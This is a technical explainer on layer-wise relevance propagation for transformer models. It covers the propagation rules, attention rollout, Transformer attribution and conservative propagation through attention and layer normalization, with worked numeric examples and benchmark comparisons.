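# Relevance propagation through attention, layer normalization and softmax in transformers

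## Relevance propagation and the parts of a transformer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a family of methods for explaining a single prediction of a neural network. LRP starts from the network's score for that prediction, such as the class "cat" or the next word "Arctic", and passes it backward through the layers until each pixel or word of the input has a share of the score, called its relevance. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) proposed the method for image classifiers, and later work extended it to text models and recurrent networks.

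Transformers, the architecture behind large language models and many image models, contain operations that the original rules do not fit. To handle them, some researchers reweight the model's attention maps with gradients or relevance, some treat the quantities that cause problems as constants during the backward pass, and some derive new rules for them. The choice between these approaches depends on a few details of what the original rules do and where a transformer departs from them.

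### Splitting a score among inputs

In a linear model, f(x) = w_1·x_1 + … + w_n·x_n + b, the split is easy. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, take the i-th summand as the relevance of the i-th input:

R_i = w_i · x_i

Relevance then depends on both the input and the model, so a feature with a large weight gets zero relevance when it is absent. Negative relevance marks evidence against the prediction. A plain gradient gives only the weight w_i, which does not depend on the input and whose sign alone does not show whether the feature counts for or against the prediction.

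The relevances also add up to the output, apart from the constant b. This is conservation, and LRP demands a strict version of it. Many explanation methods require only that the scores of the inputs sum to the output. In LRP, as Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, put it, every layer and even every neuron must hand down all the relevance it received from above. The total therefore stays the same at every depth:

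Σ R (input) = … = Σ R (last hidden layer) = f(x)

The starting score is normally a logit, the raw number a model computes for a class or word before the final softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. It can also be the difference between two logits. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, explain why a model prefers a singular verb to a plural one by starting from the logit of the predicted form minus the logit of the other. At the network's input, each token (a word or piece of a word) is a vector, so its relevance is the sum of the relevance scores of the vector's coordinates.

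Conservation alone is a weak requirement, because giving every token an equal share of the score satisfies it without explaining anything. An LRP method's explanations depend on its rules for dividing relevance at each type of layer.

### The epsilon, gamma and identity rules

Most layers of a network are linear: output neuron j computes z_j = Σ_i x_i·w_ij + b_j. The standard rule here is the epsilon rule, under which each input receives relevance in proportion to its contribution:

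R_i = Σ_j x_i·w_ij / (z_j + ε) · R_j

The small number ε takes the sign of z_j and keeps the denominator away from zero. For example, if a neuron has two inputs that contribute 6 and −2, then z_j = 4. If the layers above have assigned this neuron a relevance of 2 and ε is negligible, the inputs receive 6/4 · 2 = 3 and −2/4 · 2 = −1, which sum to the neuron's relevance. If the neuron also has a bias of 1, z_j becomes 5, the inputs receive 2.4 and −0.8, and 0.4 stays with the bias. Whether that 0.4 counts as lost is partly a matter of convention, because one can treat the bias as an extra neuron that keeps its share. Arras and colleagues point out that the input relevances sum to the logit exactly only when all biases are zero, and that setting them to zero is a useful check on an implementation.

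The epsilon rule misbehaves when large contributions cancel. Change the −2 to −5.9, and z drops to 0.1. The same relevance of 2 now splits into 120 and −118: conservation holds, but two huge numbers of opposite sign travel on to the next layer. The gamma rule dampens this by giving extra weight to contributions that agree with the sign of the output. Write z_ij for the contribution x_i·w_ij and z_ij⁺ for the same quantity with negative values set to zero. For a positive z_j the rule reads

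R_i = Σ_j (z_ij + γ·z_ij⁺) / (z_j + γ·Σ_k z_kj⁺) · R_j

and for a negative z_j the negative parts take the place of the positive ones. With γ = 1 the two inputs receive about 3.93 and −1.93 instead of 120 and −118. As γ grows, the negative contribution drops out altogether.

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, credit the gamma rule to Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, and apply it only in vision transformers, where gradients through many layers produce visibly noisy heatmaps. They saw no such noise in language models and kept the epsilon rule there. The gamma rule requires tuning the parameter γ. Their search selected γ = 0.25 for convolutions and 0.05 for the linear layers outside the attention module, and they warn that other models may need other values.

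Between the linear layers sit activation functions such as ReLU, GELU or SiLU, which act on one number at a time. With one input and one output there is nothing to divide, so the whole relevance passes through:

R_i = R_j

This is the identity rule, which most LRP variants apply even to activations that are not piecewise linear, as *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) notes.

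### Gradient × Input as an LRP rule

Gradient × Input is an older and simpler attribution method: multiply each input by the derivative of the output with respect to it. It looks like a competitor to LRP, yet one can rewrite it as a member of the family, and much of the work on transformers depends on this rewriting. Ali and colleagues define the relevance of any quantity in the network this way, so that a layer with inputs x_i and outputs y_j has

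R(x_i) = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i  and  R(y_j) = y_j · ∂f/∂y_j

The chain rule gives ∂f/∂x_i = Σ_j ∂y_j/∂x_i · ∂f/∂y_j. Multiply both sides by x_i and replace ∂f/∂y_j with R(y_j)/y_j, and a propagation rule appears:

R(x_i) = Σ_j ∂y_j/∂x_i · x_i/y_j · R(y_j)

In a linear layer, ∂y_j/∂x_i is the weight w_ij, so the formula becomes the epsilon rule with ε = 0. The ordinary backward pass in any deep learning library therefore computes LRP for all linear layers. Arras and colleagues observe that it also avoids the division, so it needs no stabilizer.

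Gradient × Input and LRP can differ at activation functions. For y = g(x), Gradient × Input multiplies relevance by x·g′(x)/g(x), while LRP's identity rule requires this factor to be 1. The factor is 1 for an active ReLU, so Gradient × Input and LRP with the epsilon rule coincide in a network of linear layers and ReLUs, a known result that *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) builds on. For SiLU, which many language models use, the factor at x = 1 is about 1.27, so plain Gradient × Input would pass back more relevance than it received. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) avoids this by replacing the derivative g′(x) in the backward pass with the ratio g(x)/x. This makes the factor 1, and LRP becomes Gradient × Input with a few modified derivatives.

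The rewriting also lets one check whether Gradient × Input conserves relevance in a given component of a network, and look for a better rule only where it does not.

### A transformer layer in formulas

A transformer represents each token of its input, or each patch of an image, as a vector. Let the rows of a matrix X hold these vectors. An attention head multiplies X by three learned matrices to obtain queries Q = XW_Q, keys K = XW_K and values V = XW_V, and then computes

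A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d),  O = AV

where d is the length of a key vector. The softmax acts on each row. If s_ji is the scaled dot product of the query of token j with the key of token i, then

A_ji = exp(s_ji) / Σ_k exp(s_jk)

The weights in each row of the attention matrix A are positive and sum to one, and the output for token j is the weighted average Σ_i A_ji·V_i of the value vectors. Queries and keys determine how much each token attends to the others, and values contain the information passed between them. An attention map is a visualization of A.

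Several heads run in parallel, and another linear layer, the output projection, maps their results back to the width of X. The model then adds this output to X. This addition is called a residual connection, and the running sum that passes through all layers is called the residual stream.

Next comes a feed-forward block, which treats every token separately. In its classic form it is a linear layer, an activation such as GELU and a second linear layer:

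FFN(x) = W_2·GELU(W_1·x)

Newer designs complicate the feed-forward block. In LLaMa 2, it computes SiLU(W_1·x) ⊙ W_2·x, where ⊙ multiplies the two branches coordinate by coordinate. Mixtral 8x7b adds a routing step that sends each token to a few of several feed-forward blocks and weights their outputs with another softmax. The block's output is again added to the residual stream.

Finally, normalization layers keep the vectors at a steady scale. The two common ones, for a vector x with N coordinates, are

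LayerNorm(x)_j = g_j · (x_j − mean(x)) / √(Var(x) + c) + b_j

RMSNorm(x)_j = g_j · x_j / √((1/N)·Σ_k x_k² + c)

with learned gains g_j and offsets b_j and a tiny constant c, often 10⁻⁶. Some models normalize before the attention and feed-forward computations (Pre-LayerNorm) and others, such as BERT, after them (Post-LayerNorm).

### Three operations that resist the rules

The rules above cover much of this layer. The query, key, value and output projections are linear, as are the subtraction of the mean and the multiplication by a gain in layer normalization. A residual connection is a sum with weights of one, so the epsilon rule splits its relevance in proportion to the two summands. The identity rule applies to activation functions. The rules do not yet cover the softmax, the multiplication of two quantities that both depend on the input, or the division in layer normalization by a factor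 computed from its own input.

Doubling every input of a linear layer without bias doubles its output. More generally, if scaling all of an operation's inputs by t scales its output by t^k, then by Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions, the terms x_i·∂y/∂x_i sum to k·y. Gradient × Input therefore returns k times the relevance that went in, and conserves it only when k = 1, as in the linear layer.

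For a product, k is 2. Let y = a·b with a = 3 and b = 2. Gradient × Input assigns 6 to a and 6 to b, although the output is only 6. The epsilon rule has the same problem on AV. Achtibat and colleagues show that treating A as the weights to attribute V, and then V as the weights to attribute A, doubles the total. The total is easy to correct, but the split is harder to decide, since giving everything to a, everything to b or half to each would all conserve relevance. Samek and colleagues use x·y as an example of where a first-order decomposition fails, because near the origin the two factors matter only jointly. Products occur in QKᵀ, in AV and in gated feed-forward blocks like those of LLaMa 2.

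The softmax has no k, because doubling its inputs sharpens the weights by an amount that depends on the inputs. Each output also depends on every input through the shared denominator, so raising one logit lowers all the other weights. The identity rule ignores this coupling because it was made for one input and one output. Rules that divide relevance in proportion to contributions have a different problem. When all N inputs are zero, each output is 1/N, which is positive even though no input contributed to it. Under the identity rule, a logit of exactly zero can receive relevance, and the next epsilon step then has to divide by that zero. Achtibat and colleagues treat the 1/N as a kind of built-in bias, which is one of their differences from Ali and colleagues.

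Normalization is at the other extreme, with k almost exactly 0. Doubling the vector x also doubles the denominator, which leaves the normalized vector unchanged except for the effect of c. Gradient × Input therefore loses nearly all relevance at every such layer, as Ali and colleagues prove for LayerNorm. This is a serious defect in a model with dozens of normalization layers. In Pre-LayerNorm models, the residual connections let some relevance bypass the normalization, but the relevance is then split incorrectly between the bypass and the block, and the explanation understates the block's contribution.

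### A worked example

One attention head with single numbers in place of vectors is enough to show the issue. Let d = 1, with one query and two tokens to attend to.

| Quantity | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Key | 1 | 0 |
| Value | 2 | −1 |
| Logit (query × key, with query ln 3 ≈ 1.099) | 1.099 | 0 |
| Attention weight | 3/4 = 0.75 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| Weight × value | 1.5 | −0.25 |

The exponentials of the logits are 3 and 1, so the softmax weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The output is 1.5 − 0.25 = 1.25. If this output is the score to explain, the relevance to distribute is also 1.25.

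The query, the two keys and the two values could each receive part of the output of 1.25. The last row of the table assigns 1.5 to the first token and −0.25 to the second, but the weight of 0.75 also depends on the input. If the query had been 0, both weights would have been 0.5 and the output would have been 0.5. The match between the query and the first key raised the output from 0.5 to 1.25, and the last row credits none of this increase to the query. The methods differ mainly in how much of the 1.25, if any, they assign to the query and keys.

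### Two tests of an explanation

Conservation of relevance cannot settle such a disagreement, because several answers satisfy it. Samek and colleagues note that "explanation" has no commonly accepted mathematical definition. Researchers therefore test for faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation reflects what the model's output depends on, mostly by altering the input.

A perturbation curve plots the model's output as the experimenter removes inputs one by one in order of relevance. If the explanation is good, the curve should fall steeply when the most relevant inputs are removed first and stay high for a long time when the least relevant are removed first. Achtibat and colleagues score an explanation by subtracting the area under the first curve from the area under the second. Higher scores are better, and a random ranking scores near zero (0.01 for one vision transformer on the ImageNet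 collection of photographs). Some experimenters instead start from an empty input and add features. Either way, the experimenter must define what a missing input is. Achtibat and colleagues set a token's whole embedding vector to zero in language models and set pixels to zero in vision models. The altered inputs may be unlike anything in the training data, and the result can depend on the replacement value. Using the area between the two curves reduces these problems but doesn't eliminate them.

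Leave-one-out (LOO) removes one token or pixel at a time and records the change in the output. It is a special case of occlusion, used both as an attribution method and as a reference for evaluating others. In the worked example, with the query held fixed, deleting the first token gives the second a weight of 1 and lowers the output from 1.25 to −1, so the first token's LOO value is 2.25. Deleting the second token raises the output to 2, so its LOO value is −0.75. Zeroing a token's key and value instead of deleting it gives LOO values of 1.75 and −0.25. Both pairs sum to 1.5, more than the head's output of 1.25, so LOO values need not be conserved.

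LOO can also miss redundant evidence. If two words carry the same information, removing only one may not change the output, in which case both score zero. A perturbation curve removes inputs cumulatively, so it shows the drop once both words are gone. LOO also takes a lot of compute on long texts because it needs one forward pass per token, whereas LRP needs a single backward pass at any length.

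## The first view: weight the attention maps by gradients and relevance

In a transformer, only attention moves information from one token to another. An explanation can therefore follow the attention matrices from the output back to the input without needing a rule for every operation in between. But attention weights alone are the same for every class, so a map that explains "cat" rather than "dog" needs another factor that depends on the class. Methods that take this approach compute this factor from gradients, sometimes together with LRP relevance.

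### The dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019, researchers disagreed about whether attention weights explain anything. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared the attention weights of recurrent text classifiers with gradient-based importance scores. The rank correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement, was about 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts. They also searched for alternative weights that left a prediction unchanged. In one negative review, they moved the attention from "waste" to "was" while the output stayed at 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each text and detached them from the parameters that normally compute attention weights. They added that a second possible explanation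 does not make the first one wrong. They then gave various attention weights to a simpler classifier that saw each word in isolation. On diabetes diagnoses from hospital records, it reached an F1 score of 0.75 with the original network's weights, 0.40 with uniform weights and 0.50 with adversarial ones, so the learned weights contained information about which words matter. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asked why anyone who wants importance scores for input words should prefer attention to methods designed to produce them.

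### Attention rollout

The recurrent networks in this dispute had a single attention layer, but a transformer has many. In the deeper layers, the vector at a token's position already mixes information from the whole input, so a large weight on position 5 in layer 10 is weak evidence of the fifth input token's importance. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, and found nearly uniform attention weights above the third layer.

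Their remedy, attention rollout, traces the weights back to the input. For each layer l, it averages the attention matrices of all heads into one matrix W_l. It then accounts for the residual connection, which carries each token's own vector forward, by averaging W_l with the identity matrix I. Finally it multiplies the results over all L layers:

A_l = 0.5·W_l + 0.5·I

rollout = A_L · … · A_2 · A_1

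Two layers and two tokens are enough for an example.

| | Attention to tokens 1 and 2 | After averaging with the identity |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, token 1 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.8 and 0.2 |
| Layer 1, token 2 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.1 and 0.9 |
| Layer 2, token 1 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| Layer 2, token 2 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.2 and 0.8 |

Suppose the model reads its prediction from the final vector of token 1. Information from token 2 can stay at position 2 in layer 1 and move to position 1 in layer 2, which contributes 0.9 · 0.4 = 0.36. It can also move to position 1 in layer 1 and stay there in layer 2, which contributes 0.2 · 0.6 = 0.12. Rollout therefore gives token 2 a score of 0.48 and token 1 a score of 0.52. The attention weights of layer 2 alone would give token 2 a score of 0.8.

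Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout with a form of leave-one-out (LOO), replacing each word in turn with a placeholder and measuring the change in the probability of the correct answer. Over 2,000 sentences, the rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for the last layer's attention and 0.71 for rollout. On a sentiment task with the pretrained model DistilBERT, they compared raw attention and rollout with input gradients and found much weaker correlations of 0.09 and 0.13.

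Abnar and Zuidema themselves warned that rollout makes many simplifying assumptions. It treats a vector as a mixture of input tokens in proportion to the attention weights, although the layers in between transform the vectors in other ways. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) calls the method empirically motivated but not theoretically justified. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses it only to describe propagation through attention and makes no claim about how the hidden vectors evolve. In decoders, rollout is also biased toward the first tokens, because a token can attend only to earlier ones, so more positions can attend to the first tokens.

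Rollout is also independent of the class. If a photograph shows a dog and a cat, it produces one map for both. It also cannot distinguish a patch that supports the class from one that counts against it. Class independence matters less in some applications. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) still applies rollout, alongside a gradient-weighted version, to photographs that each contain one labelled object. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) prefers rollout to gradient methods because it more closely reflects how the model routes information in the forward pass.

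### Transformer attribution

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) kept the product over layers but replaced the attention matrices in it. Their method, which they later called Transformer attribution, first runs LRP backward from the chosen class, starting with a relevance of 1 instead of the logit. In linear layers, only positive contributions receive relevance. For a neuron with a positive output, this is the limit of the gamma rule as γ goes to infinity.

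Additions and matrix products need more care. At a residual connection whose summands nearly cancel, such as e¹⁰ and 1 − e¹⁰, the proportional rule again produces huge shares of opposite sign, and in a matrix product such as AV it doubles the total. Chefer and colleagues handle both with one normalization. Let S be the relevance that arrives at the operation, and let S_u and S_v be the totals that the proportional rule would assign to the operands u and v. The rescaled relevance of an entry u_i is

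R̄(u_i) = R(u_i) · |S_u| / (|S_u| + |S_v|) · S / S_u

and the formula for v has the same form. The totals for u and v now sum to S, and neither can exceed it. In a product AV, the attention matrix and the values each get half. In the residual example, each summand gets almost exactly half. This stops the explosion, but at a price. The summand that counted against the output ends up with positive relevance, because the formula uses absolute values. The bound also applies only to each operand's total, so large entries that cancel within one operand can remain large.

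The purpose of this backward pass is to obtain a relevance matrix R_A for every attention matrix A. The method then multiplies R_A entry by entry with the gradient ∇A, the derivative of the class score with respect to the attention weights. It sets negative entries to zero (written ⁺), averages over heads, adds the identity for the residual connection and multiplies over layers:

Ā_l = I + mean over heads of (∇A_l ⊙ R_A,l)⁺

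C = Ā_L · … · Ā_2 · Ā_1

Classifiers such as BERT and the vision transformer ViT predict the class from a classification token, so the explanation is this token's row of C. In ViT, each entry belongs to a patch of 16 × 16 pixels, and interpolation turns the grid of patches into a heatmap.

Chefer and colleagues use the gradient to make the map specific to a class, since they found that LRP alone produced nearly the same map for every class. Multiplying the gradient by relevance is harder to justify. Achtibat and colleagues object that the product approximates a mean squared relevance, which differs from relevance defined as shares that add up to the output. To see why, suppose R_A is computed by Gradient × Input. Then R_A = A ⊙ ∇A, and multiplying by ∇A again gives A ⊙ (∇A)², which is never negative, so a token that lowers the class score would look like evidence for the class. The LRP rules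 of Chefer and colleagues differ from Gradient × Input, so their product can be negative, but its sign has no clear meaning.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) states that LRP for transformers conserves relevance at each layer. For Transformer attribution, this can apply only to the internal LRP pass. The method then multiplies by gradients, removes negative entries and multiplies the layers' maps together, so the final token scores no longer sum to the starting relevance.

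### Gradient-weighted rollout and cross-attention

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, dropped the LRP pass and used the attention matrix itself:

Ā = mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

R ← R + Ā·R

Here R starts as the identity matrix, and each layer updates it. For a model with only self-attention, the result is the product of the matrices I + Ā over all layers, so the method is gradient-weighted rollout. It is much easier to implement than LRP because it needs only a few hooks on the attention modules, whereas LRP requires a custom version of every layer.

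The product A ⊙ ∇A is Gradient × Input for the attention weights. In the single-head example from the previous section, the derivatives with respect to the two weights are the values, 2 and −1, so A ⊙ ∇A gives 1.5 and −0.25. Setting negative entries to zero leaves 1.5 and 0.

In the two-layer example, adding the gradient to rollout makes the token scores depend on the class. Suppose that in layer 2 the class score has derivatives of −1 and 2 with respect to the attention weights of token 1, and derivatives of zero for token 2, because the classifier does not read token 2's final vector. In layer 1, let the derivatives be 0.5 and −1 for token 1, and 1 and 0.5 for token 2. The method gives token 1 a score of 1.62 and token 2 a score of 2.24. For an opposite class, whose derivatives all have the reverse sign, the scores are 1.2 and 0.48, so token 1 ranks higher instead. Plain rollout would give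 0.52 and 0.48 for both classes.

The second paper also extended the approach to cross-attention, in which the queries come from one set of tokens and the keys and values from another, for example words that attend to regions of an image. The method keeps one relevance map for each pairing: text to text, image to image, text to image and image to text. The first two start as the identity and the others as zero, since text and image have not yet exchanged anything. When text attends to image regions, the text-to-image map changes by

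R_ti ← R_ti + (R̄_tt)ᵀ · Ā · R̄_ii

The two outer factors account for earlier mixing within the text and within the image. The bars denote a rescaling that removes the identity from the map, scales each row to sum to one, and adds the identity back. Without this rescaling, the mixing between tokens would count for too little, because multiplying by gradients makes its entries small compared with the 1s on the diagonal. A corresponding rule updates the text-to-text map with text information that returns through the image. In encoder-decoder models, the same approach links each decoder token to the encoder's tokens. In the object detector DETR, each decoder token represents one candidate object, and its row of the map is the heatmap for that object.

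### What Chefer and colleagues found

Both papers tested ViT on the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, masking 10% to 90% of the pixels in the order given by an explanation and computing the area under the accuracy curve. The first paper also thresholded the heatmaps and compared them with human-drawn outlines of the object in 4,276 images. The overlap score below is the average ratio of the shared area to the combined area, in percent.

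| Method | Least relevant removed first (higher is better) | Most relevant removed first (lower is better) | Overlap with the object (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention of the last layer | 45.55 | 23.99 | 46.37 |
| Attention rollout | 53.10 | 20.05 | 55.42 |
| Grad-CAM on the last attention layer | 41.52 | 34.06 | 40.82 |
| Older LRP rules, down to the pixels | 43.49 | 41.94 | 32.89 |
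| Older LRP rules, last attention map only | 50.49 | 19.64 | 57.94 |
| Transformer attribution | 54.16 | 17.03 | 61.95 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 54.61 | 17.32 | not reported |

Grad-CAM, a method from convolutional networks, weights a layer's feature maps by their gradients. Transformer attribution beats all the older methods, but it leads plain rollout by only about one point in the first column and three in the second. Much of its performance comes from the last layer, since it scored 52.43, 18.01 and 59.93 using that layer alone. The low scores for LRP down to the pixels are weak evidence about LRP in general, because this baseline used rules that do not fit a transformer.

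The overlap score also doesn't measure faithfulness. If a model recognizes a dog by its snout, a map of the whole dog scores higher than an accurate map. Chefer and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether an explanation should cover the whole object or only the regions that determine the label.

Chefer and colleagues' language test has a similar problem. They fine-tuned BERT to classify film reviews, then compared the top 10 to 80 tokens of each explanation with passages people had marked as reasons for the verdict. Transformer attribution scored highest at every token count, while rollout mostly highlighted the separator token. But people tend to mark whole sentences, and they note that this favours a method that highlights both positive and negative words.

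The second paper used LXMERT, a model that answers questions about pictures, on 10,000 questions. Removing the most relevant image regions first gave an area under the accuracy curve of 51.10 for the new method, 52.75 for Transformer attribution and 57.23 for rollout. Removing the most relevant words first gave 21.61, 21.68 and 39.29. Restoring LRP relevance to the new method made no difference or slightly worsened the results, and Chefer and colleagues recommend leaving it out.

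The largest gap appeared with DETR. Chefer and colleagues turned each object's heatmap into an outline and scored it against human outlines in 5,000 photographs. The average precision was 13.1 for the new method, 7.2 for Transformer attribution and 0.1 for rollout. The test was more lenient than usual, accepting an overlap of 0.2 instead of 0.5 and leaving out small objects. The baselines were also at a disadvantage because they were designed for self-attention and had to be adapted. The experiment is good evidence that cross-attention needs its own rules, but weaker evidence about how the methods compare in ordinary language models.

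### Objections and replies

Achtibat and colleagues object that these methods find only evidence in favour of a class, so a token that counts against it can look the same as one that has no effect. When there are only two classes, explaining the opposite class can recover the missing evidence. In the film reviews, Chefer and colleagues got separate maps for the positive and negative verdicts. BERT splits "joyless" into "joy" and "less", and the two pieces supported different verdicts. But with a thousand classes, there is no single opposite class to explain.

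*Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) instead changes the weighting, and tries both the full signed gradient and its absolute value. The absolute value removes the distinction between evidence for and against the class. Keeping the sign causes a different problem when layers are multiplied together. Two negative entries along a path give a positive product, so evidence against the class in both layers would appear to support it.

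Coarseness is a problem mainly for images, where each patch gets one score. Achtibat and colleagues show maps with checkerboard artifacts. For text, one score per token is usually what the reader wants. Decoders can also produce other artifacts. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to a model that generates text about images and found large artifacts at the last two image patches, possibly because of the causal mask.

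Another objection concerns the value vectors. A token can receive a large attention weight and still contribute little if its value vector is short or points in an irrelevant direction. *Contribution Weights* (2026) expresses this as a product of three quantities: the attention weight, the relative length of the projected value vector and its alignment with the attention output. Plain rollout uses only the first. Gradient weighting largely answers the objection, because the derivative of the class score f with respect to an attention weight already contains the value vector:

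∂f/∂A_ji = V_i · ∂f/∂O_j

where O_j is the head's output for token j. A short value vector, or one orthogonal to the direction that matters for the class, makes this derivative small.

The same reply only partly works for the feed-forward blocks, where language models store factual knowledge, according to research that Achtibat and colleagues cite. A layer's gradient reflects every block above it, including the feed-forward ones. But the product over layers still uses an identity matrix to represent everything that happens to a token outside attention. If a feed-forward block erases or amplifies part of a token's vector, the method passes the lower layers' scores through it unchanged.

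The method also cannot assign scores to the neurons inside those blocks, because its matrices relate positions to one another and contain no entries for neurons. This limitation is acceptable if the goal is only a heatmap of the input, but finding the neuron behind the answer "Arctic" requires a different method.

### Choosing among heads

Most successors since 2024 change how the method combines attention heads. Chefer and colleagues weight the heads by gradients and then average them. Song, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information*, kept Transformer attribution but let relevance pass only through selected heads. They select a head if it regularly attends to a particular grammatical relation, such as that between a verb and its subject, or if it puts its largest weight on one fixed relative position more than 80% of the time. They report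 gains of more than 3% on two token-masking measures for classification and 33% on a precision measure for question answering. The selection makes explanations tidier, but it treats the remaining heads as irrelevant, and a head with no grammatical role may be decisive for some predictions.

*GMAR* (2025) instead takes the weights from the model, scoring each head by its gradients before rollout. *There is More to Attention* (2025) multiplies attention by class gradients, combines the layers, and then filters the result statistically across heads. *DEX-AR* (2026), which explains models that generate text about images, computes gradients specific to each layer, whereas gradient-weighted rollout differentiates only the final output. *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability* (2026) finds that earlier maps of this kind can still be diffuse or only partly specific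 to a class.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) departs furthest from a fixed formula. It treats the attention weights of different heads as features and learns to combine them to predict the effect of removing parts of the input. The resulting attributions are about as good as those of methods that need far more computation. Some heads' weights therefore carry information about what the output depends on, but the method needs removal experiments to learn which heads do.

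## The second view: hold attention weights and normalization constant

Multiplying attention maps across layers gives no scores to feed-forward neurons, and the token scores don't add up to the output. Ali and colleagues avoid both problems by starting from Gradient × Input, which works for every quantity in the network, and repairing it where it fails to conserve relevance. They found that in transformers it fails mainly in the attention head and in layer normalization. In each, they treat one factor as a constant during the backward pass. Achtibat and colleagues call this method CP-LRP, where CP stands for conservative propagation.

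### The surplus in an attention head

Let x_i be the vectors that supply an attention head's keys and values, and x′_j the vectors that supply its queries. In self-attention these are the same vectors, but it helps to count their roles separately. Ali and colleagues leave out the value projection, because it is an ordinary linear layer, and write the head as

y_j = Σ_i A_ji·x_i

The weights A_ji are the softmax of logits s_ji, and each logit is a product of x_i and x′_j through learned matrices.

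The sum of Gradient × Input over a group of inputs is the rate at which the score f changes when all of those inputs grow by the same percentage. We can compute this rate for each role in turn.

If only the values grow, y_j grows in proportion, so the values receive exactly R(y_j), the relevance that arrived at the output. If only the keys grow, every logit grows in proportion. The softmax turns a change in s_ji into a change in y_j at the rate A_ji·(x_i − y_j), so the keys add

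Σ_i A_ji·s_ji·(x_i − y_j) = Cov_j(s, x)

multiplied by ∂f/∂y_j. This is the covariance between logits and inputs, with the attention weights as probabilities, because y_j is the average of the x_i under those weights. The queries scale the logits in the same way and add the same amount again. The total is

Σ_i R(x_i) + Σ_j R(x′_j) = Σ_j R(y_j) + 2·Σ_j Cov_j(s, x)·∂f/∂y_j

Ali and colleagues state this for logits and inputs with a mean of zero, but the result holds without that assumption. The surplus disappears only if the covariance terms are zero or cancel out, which is unlikely because the logits are functions of the inputs.

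In the worked example from the first section, the output is 1.25 and the covariance between logits and values is 0.618. Gradient × Input therefore assigns 1.25 to the values, 0.618 to the query and 0.618 to the first key, for a total of 2.486. The second key gets nothing because it is zero.

Dividing by two would not fix this. Swapping the two values changes the output to −0.25 and the covariance to −0.618, so the total is −1.486, almost six times the output. In a model with many heads, some will get too much credit in the explanation and others too little.

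### The loss in layer normalization

The same reasoning works for LayerNorm. Subtracting the mean is linear and conserves relevance, which leaves the division. Let x̃ be the centred vector, v its variance and c the small constant in the denominator, so that y = x̃/√(v + c). Scaling x̃ by a factor t gives t·x̃/√(t²·v + c), and the rate of change at t = 1 is

y·(1 − v/(v + c)) = y·c/(v + c)

The relevance that comes out at the bottom of the layer is therefore

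Σ_i R(x_i) = c/(v + c) · Σ_j R(y_j)

With c = 10⁻⁶ and a variance of 1, about one part in a million survives.

Individual coordinates of the vector can keep large relevances that cancel when summed. For example, suppose RMSNorm is applied to a token with coordinates 1 and 7. Their root mean square is 5, so the normalized coordinates are 0.2 and 1.4. If the score is the sum of these, 1.6, Gradient × Input assigns 0.168 to the first coordinate and −0.168 to the second. The second coordinate supplied most of the score, but its relevance is negative because increasing it also increases the denominator, which shrinks the first normalized coordinate. The token's relevance is the sum over its coordinates, which is zero.

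### Two rules and how to implement them

Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights as fixed numbers when they explain a prediction. The head then becomes a linear layer with weights A_ji, and the epsilon rule with ε = 0 applies to each coordinate:

R(x_i) = Σ_j A_ji·x_i / (Σ_k A_jk·x_k) · R(y_j)

In the worked example, the two values receive 1.5 and −0.25, which sum to the output of 1.25. The query and the keys receive zero.

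For LayerNorm they treat the factor 1/√(v + c) as fixed. Only the subtraction of the mean remains, and it is a linear layer whose weights are δ_ij − 1/N, where δ_ij is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. The fixed factor cancels, and the rule is

R(x_i) = Σ_j x_i·(δ_ij − 1/N) / (Σ_k x_k·(δ_kj − 1/N)) · R(y_j)

RMSNorm has no mean to subtract, so relevance passes through unchanged. The coordinates 1 and 7 receive 0.2 and 1.4.

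Ali and colleagues define N in the LayerNorm rule as the number of tokens in the input, and elsewhere describe the mean as an average over the activations of a channel. But LayerNorm in a transformer averages over the features of a single token, so an implementation should use the length of that token's vector as N. Averaging over tokens instead would shift relevance from one word to another.

In practice nobody has to code either formula. The library PyTorch has a function, detach(), that returns a quantity with its value unchanged but makes automatic differentiation treat it as a constant. The method needs two edits to the model's code:

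y_j = Σ_i detach(A_ji)·x_i

y = (x − mean(x)) / detach(√(Var(x) + c))

The model's predictions stay the same, and ordinary Gradient × Input on the edited model produces the relevance scores. This version keeps the layer's own mean, so the wording about N causes no error. It is slightly faster than unmodified Gradient × Input, taking 0.012 seconds per film-review sentence compared with 0.017, because the backward pass skips the queries and keys.

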